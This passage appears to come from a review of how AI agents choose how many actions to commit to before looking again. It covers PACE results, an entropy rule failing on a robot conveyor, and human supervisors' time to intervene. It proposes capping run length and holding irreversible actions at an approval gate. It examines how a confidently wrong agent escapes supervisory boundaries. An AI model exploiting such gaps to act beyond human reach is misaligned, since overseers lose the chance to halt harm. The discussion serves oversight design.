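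Li, Wang and their co-authors warn that an inaccurate world model can produce false agreement among its predicted futures. They also stress that agreement does not estimate how likely the model is to be wrong.

### Choosing actions and depth together

PACE, by Li, Yang and colleagues, trains a single 7-billion-parameter model to choose both its actions and its commitment horizon. At each decision, the model writes eight actions and picks a depth of 1, 2, 4 or 8. The agent executes that many actions and discards the rest. Every decision uses one unit of a fixed budget, whatever its depth, and the attempt fails if the budget runs out.

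The agent's budget of six decisions explains why neither short nor long runs alone could solve the Sokoban puzzle from the first section. The solution took 10 moves. If the agent checked the board after every move, it would run out of decisions after six moves. Runs of four moves allowed up to 24 moves, but the first run left the box stuck in the corner, so the five remaining decisions were useless.

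Li, Yang and their co-authors also proved when varying the depth must help. Suppose an agent always uses depth $h$ and reaches a particular situation $x^*$ with probability $\rho$. Let $Q(x^*,d)$ be its chance of success if it uses depth $d$ there and depth $h$ at all later decisions. If some other depth $h'$ is better in that situation, so that

$$\Delta = Q(x^*,h') - Q(x^*,h) > 0,$$

then switching to $h'$ only there raises the overall chance of success by exactly $\rho\Delta$. For example, suppose 40% of attempts reach a risky push, and looking right after it raises the chance of success from 30% to 55%. Success then rises by $0.4 \times 0.25$, or 10 percentage points.

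The situation $x^*$ includes the whole history of the attempt, so it can occur only once per attempt, and the two agents behave identically unless they reach it. If $h$ was the best fixed depth on the menu, the new agent outperforms every fixed depth on the menu. This proves that a better rule exists, but the model still has to learn to recognise the situations where it should switch.

The model learned first from solved examples and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for finishing within the budget. The researchers tested it on two visual puzzles and two sets of text-based tasks (household chores and simple science experiments). The table gives success rates in percent.

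| Setting | Decisions allowed | Best fixed depth | Depth chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding tile puzzle | 15 | 45.3 | 60.9 |
| Sokoban | 6 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Chores, familiar rooms | 9 | 45.7 | 54.3 |
| Chores, new rooms | 9 | 38.5 | 48.7 |
| Science, short tasks | 6 | 34.8 | 44.9 |
| Science, medium tasks | 9 | 58.2 | 69.1 |
| Science, long tasks | 18 | 44.3 | 57.4 |

The gains range from 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points, and the model made fewer decisions in every setting. The Sokoban gain is weak evidence because, judging by the percentages, the test probably had 64 puzzles, so the difference would be two puzzles. The fixed depths were also at a disadvantage because they ran on a model trained to vary its depth. On the tile puzzle, a fixed depth had reached 48.4% before the reinforcement learning. Measured against that score, the gain falls from 15.6 to 12.5 percentage points.

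On the medium science tasks, the model chose depth 8 in 83% of its decisions, yet it succeeded 20 percentage points more often than when it always used depth 8. A few short runs in the right places may therefore be enough to produce the gain, although the experiment doesn't show which ones mattered.

Simpler ways of varying the depth did worse. On the same trained model, rules based on entropy beat the best fixed depth in only one of the seven settings. The researchers also asked nine existing models to choose their own depth without special training, and this beat the model's best fixed depth in 10 of 36 comparisons across the four environments. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, solved 58% of Sokoban puzzles when it chose its own depth and 44% with its best fixed depth, but on short science tasks, choosing its own depth lowered its score from 58% to 46%. These comparisons favour fixed depths somewhat,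 because the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results.

### The entropy rule on a conveyor belt

Li, Han and colleagues at Karlsruhe tested the entropy rule on their conveyor belt with π0.5. The rule never beat the best fixed length, and it failed on both the stationary and the fast belt.

One reason was that the first new action took 0.285 seconds to arrive with the 20 candidate chunks, compared with 0.144 seconds for an ordinary chunk. A cube on the fast belt travels another 0.7 centimetres in the extra time. Liang and colleagues had measured an added delay of only about 0.02 seconds on different hardware, so better equipment might solve the problem.

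The second reason would apply even on faster hardware. Entropy is high when a scene is unfamiliar or several movements are equally good, and the Karlsruhe team argue that a new image doesn't change the decision in either case. A confident policy produces low entropy, and it can be confident just before the object moves away. For example, all 20 plans may reach for the cube's current position, so the rule allows a long run of actions at the moment when a new image would help most.

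The team measured the delay, but the point about confidence is their interpretation. They didn't report how often entropy was low when a new image would have helped. The test covered only one policy on one task, with 45 attempts per setting. Still, it shows that uncertainty is an unreliable guide to when an agent should look. That depends on whether a new observation would change what the agent does next.

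### What a supervisor needs

None of these methods accounts for how long a person needs to step in. Zhao and colleagues reward success alone, and Li, Yang and colleagues train for success within a limited number of decisions. The other methods base run lengths on entropy, attention, planned speed or predicted consequences, and their developers judge them mainly by the robot's success rate.

A supervisor most needs a boundary when the agent is wrong and doesn't know it. Suppose a user asks a robot for the blue cup, and the robot mistakes the green one for it. Its candidate plans may all reach for the green cup, and its predicted futures may all agree. A method that uses this agreement to decide how far to commit will choose a long run, and the agent will have no reason to ask for help. This is an inference from how the methods work, since none of the experiments measured whether a supervisor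 could step in.

Some signals are less affected by this problem. A robot reaching for the wrong cup will probably still slow down before it grasps, so the speed method would still set a boundary there. But with either method, the robot runs to the maximum length if the warning sign is missing, whether that sign is a dip in speed or a divergence between predicted futures.

Adaptive run lengths can still help a supervisor overall. In an invented example, harm becomes final 12 seconds after its first sign, a person needs 6 seconds to step in, and the scaffold checks for a halt command only between runs. The agent commits to 5-second runs when it is unsure and 20-second runs when it is confident. Over 100 runs, it makes 4 mistakes in 20 short runs and 2 in 80 long ones. The person can stop every mistake in the short runs but only 30% of those in the long runs, and so misses 1.4 mistakes on average.

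If every run lasted 17 seconds, the average length here, the person would miss about 3.9 of the 6 mistakes. The adaptive agent is therefore safer in this example, although every mistake the person misses is one the agent was confident about. If all 6 mistakes happened in runs where the agent was confident, the person would miss 4.2, slightly more than with the fixed length.

### Putting a limit on the agent's choice

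A designer could let the agent choose its run length but have the scaffold cap it:

$$h = \min\{h_{\text{agent}},\; h_{\text{time}},\; h_{\text{rev}}\}.$$

Here $h_{\text{agent}}$ is the length the agent prefers, $h_{\text{time}}$ is the number of actions that fit into the time limit, and $h_{\text{rev}}$ is the number of actions before the first irreversible one. If the next action is irreversible, $h_{\text{rev}}$ is zero, and the scaffold holds the action at an approval gate.

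In the first section's example, harm became final after 30 seconds and the person needed 9, which leaves a time limit of 21 seconds. Suppose the agent plans eight tool calls of 4 seconds each. The time limit allows five. If the fourth call sends an email to a customer, the run ends after three. The scaffold should also run a timer, because calls can take longer than expected, but a timer can't end a call that the executor can't interrupt.

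The limit on irreversible actions can help even when no person is watching. In one of the science tasks, a model that had to write eight actions at a time was asked to find out whether an apricot conducts electricity. In a single batch, it tried to wire the apricot to a light bulb, looked at the bulb and gave its final answer by putting the apricot in the box for conductors. None of the wiring commands had worked. If the scaffold had ended the batch before the final answer, the model could have discovered that the bulb wasn't connected.

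Such limits can make an agent slower. On the medium science tasks, Li, Yang and colleagues' model chose an average depth of about 7. Capping the depth at 4 would nearly double the number of decisions needed for the same actions. A cap of several seconds would rarely affect a robot whose runs last less than a second, but it could matter a great deal for a software agent whose scripts run for minutes.
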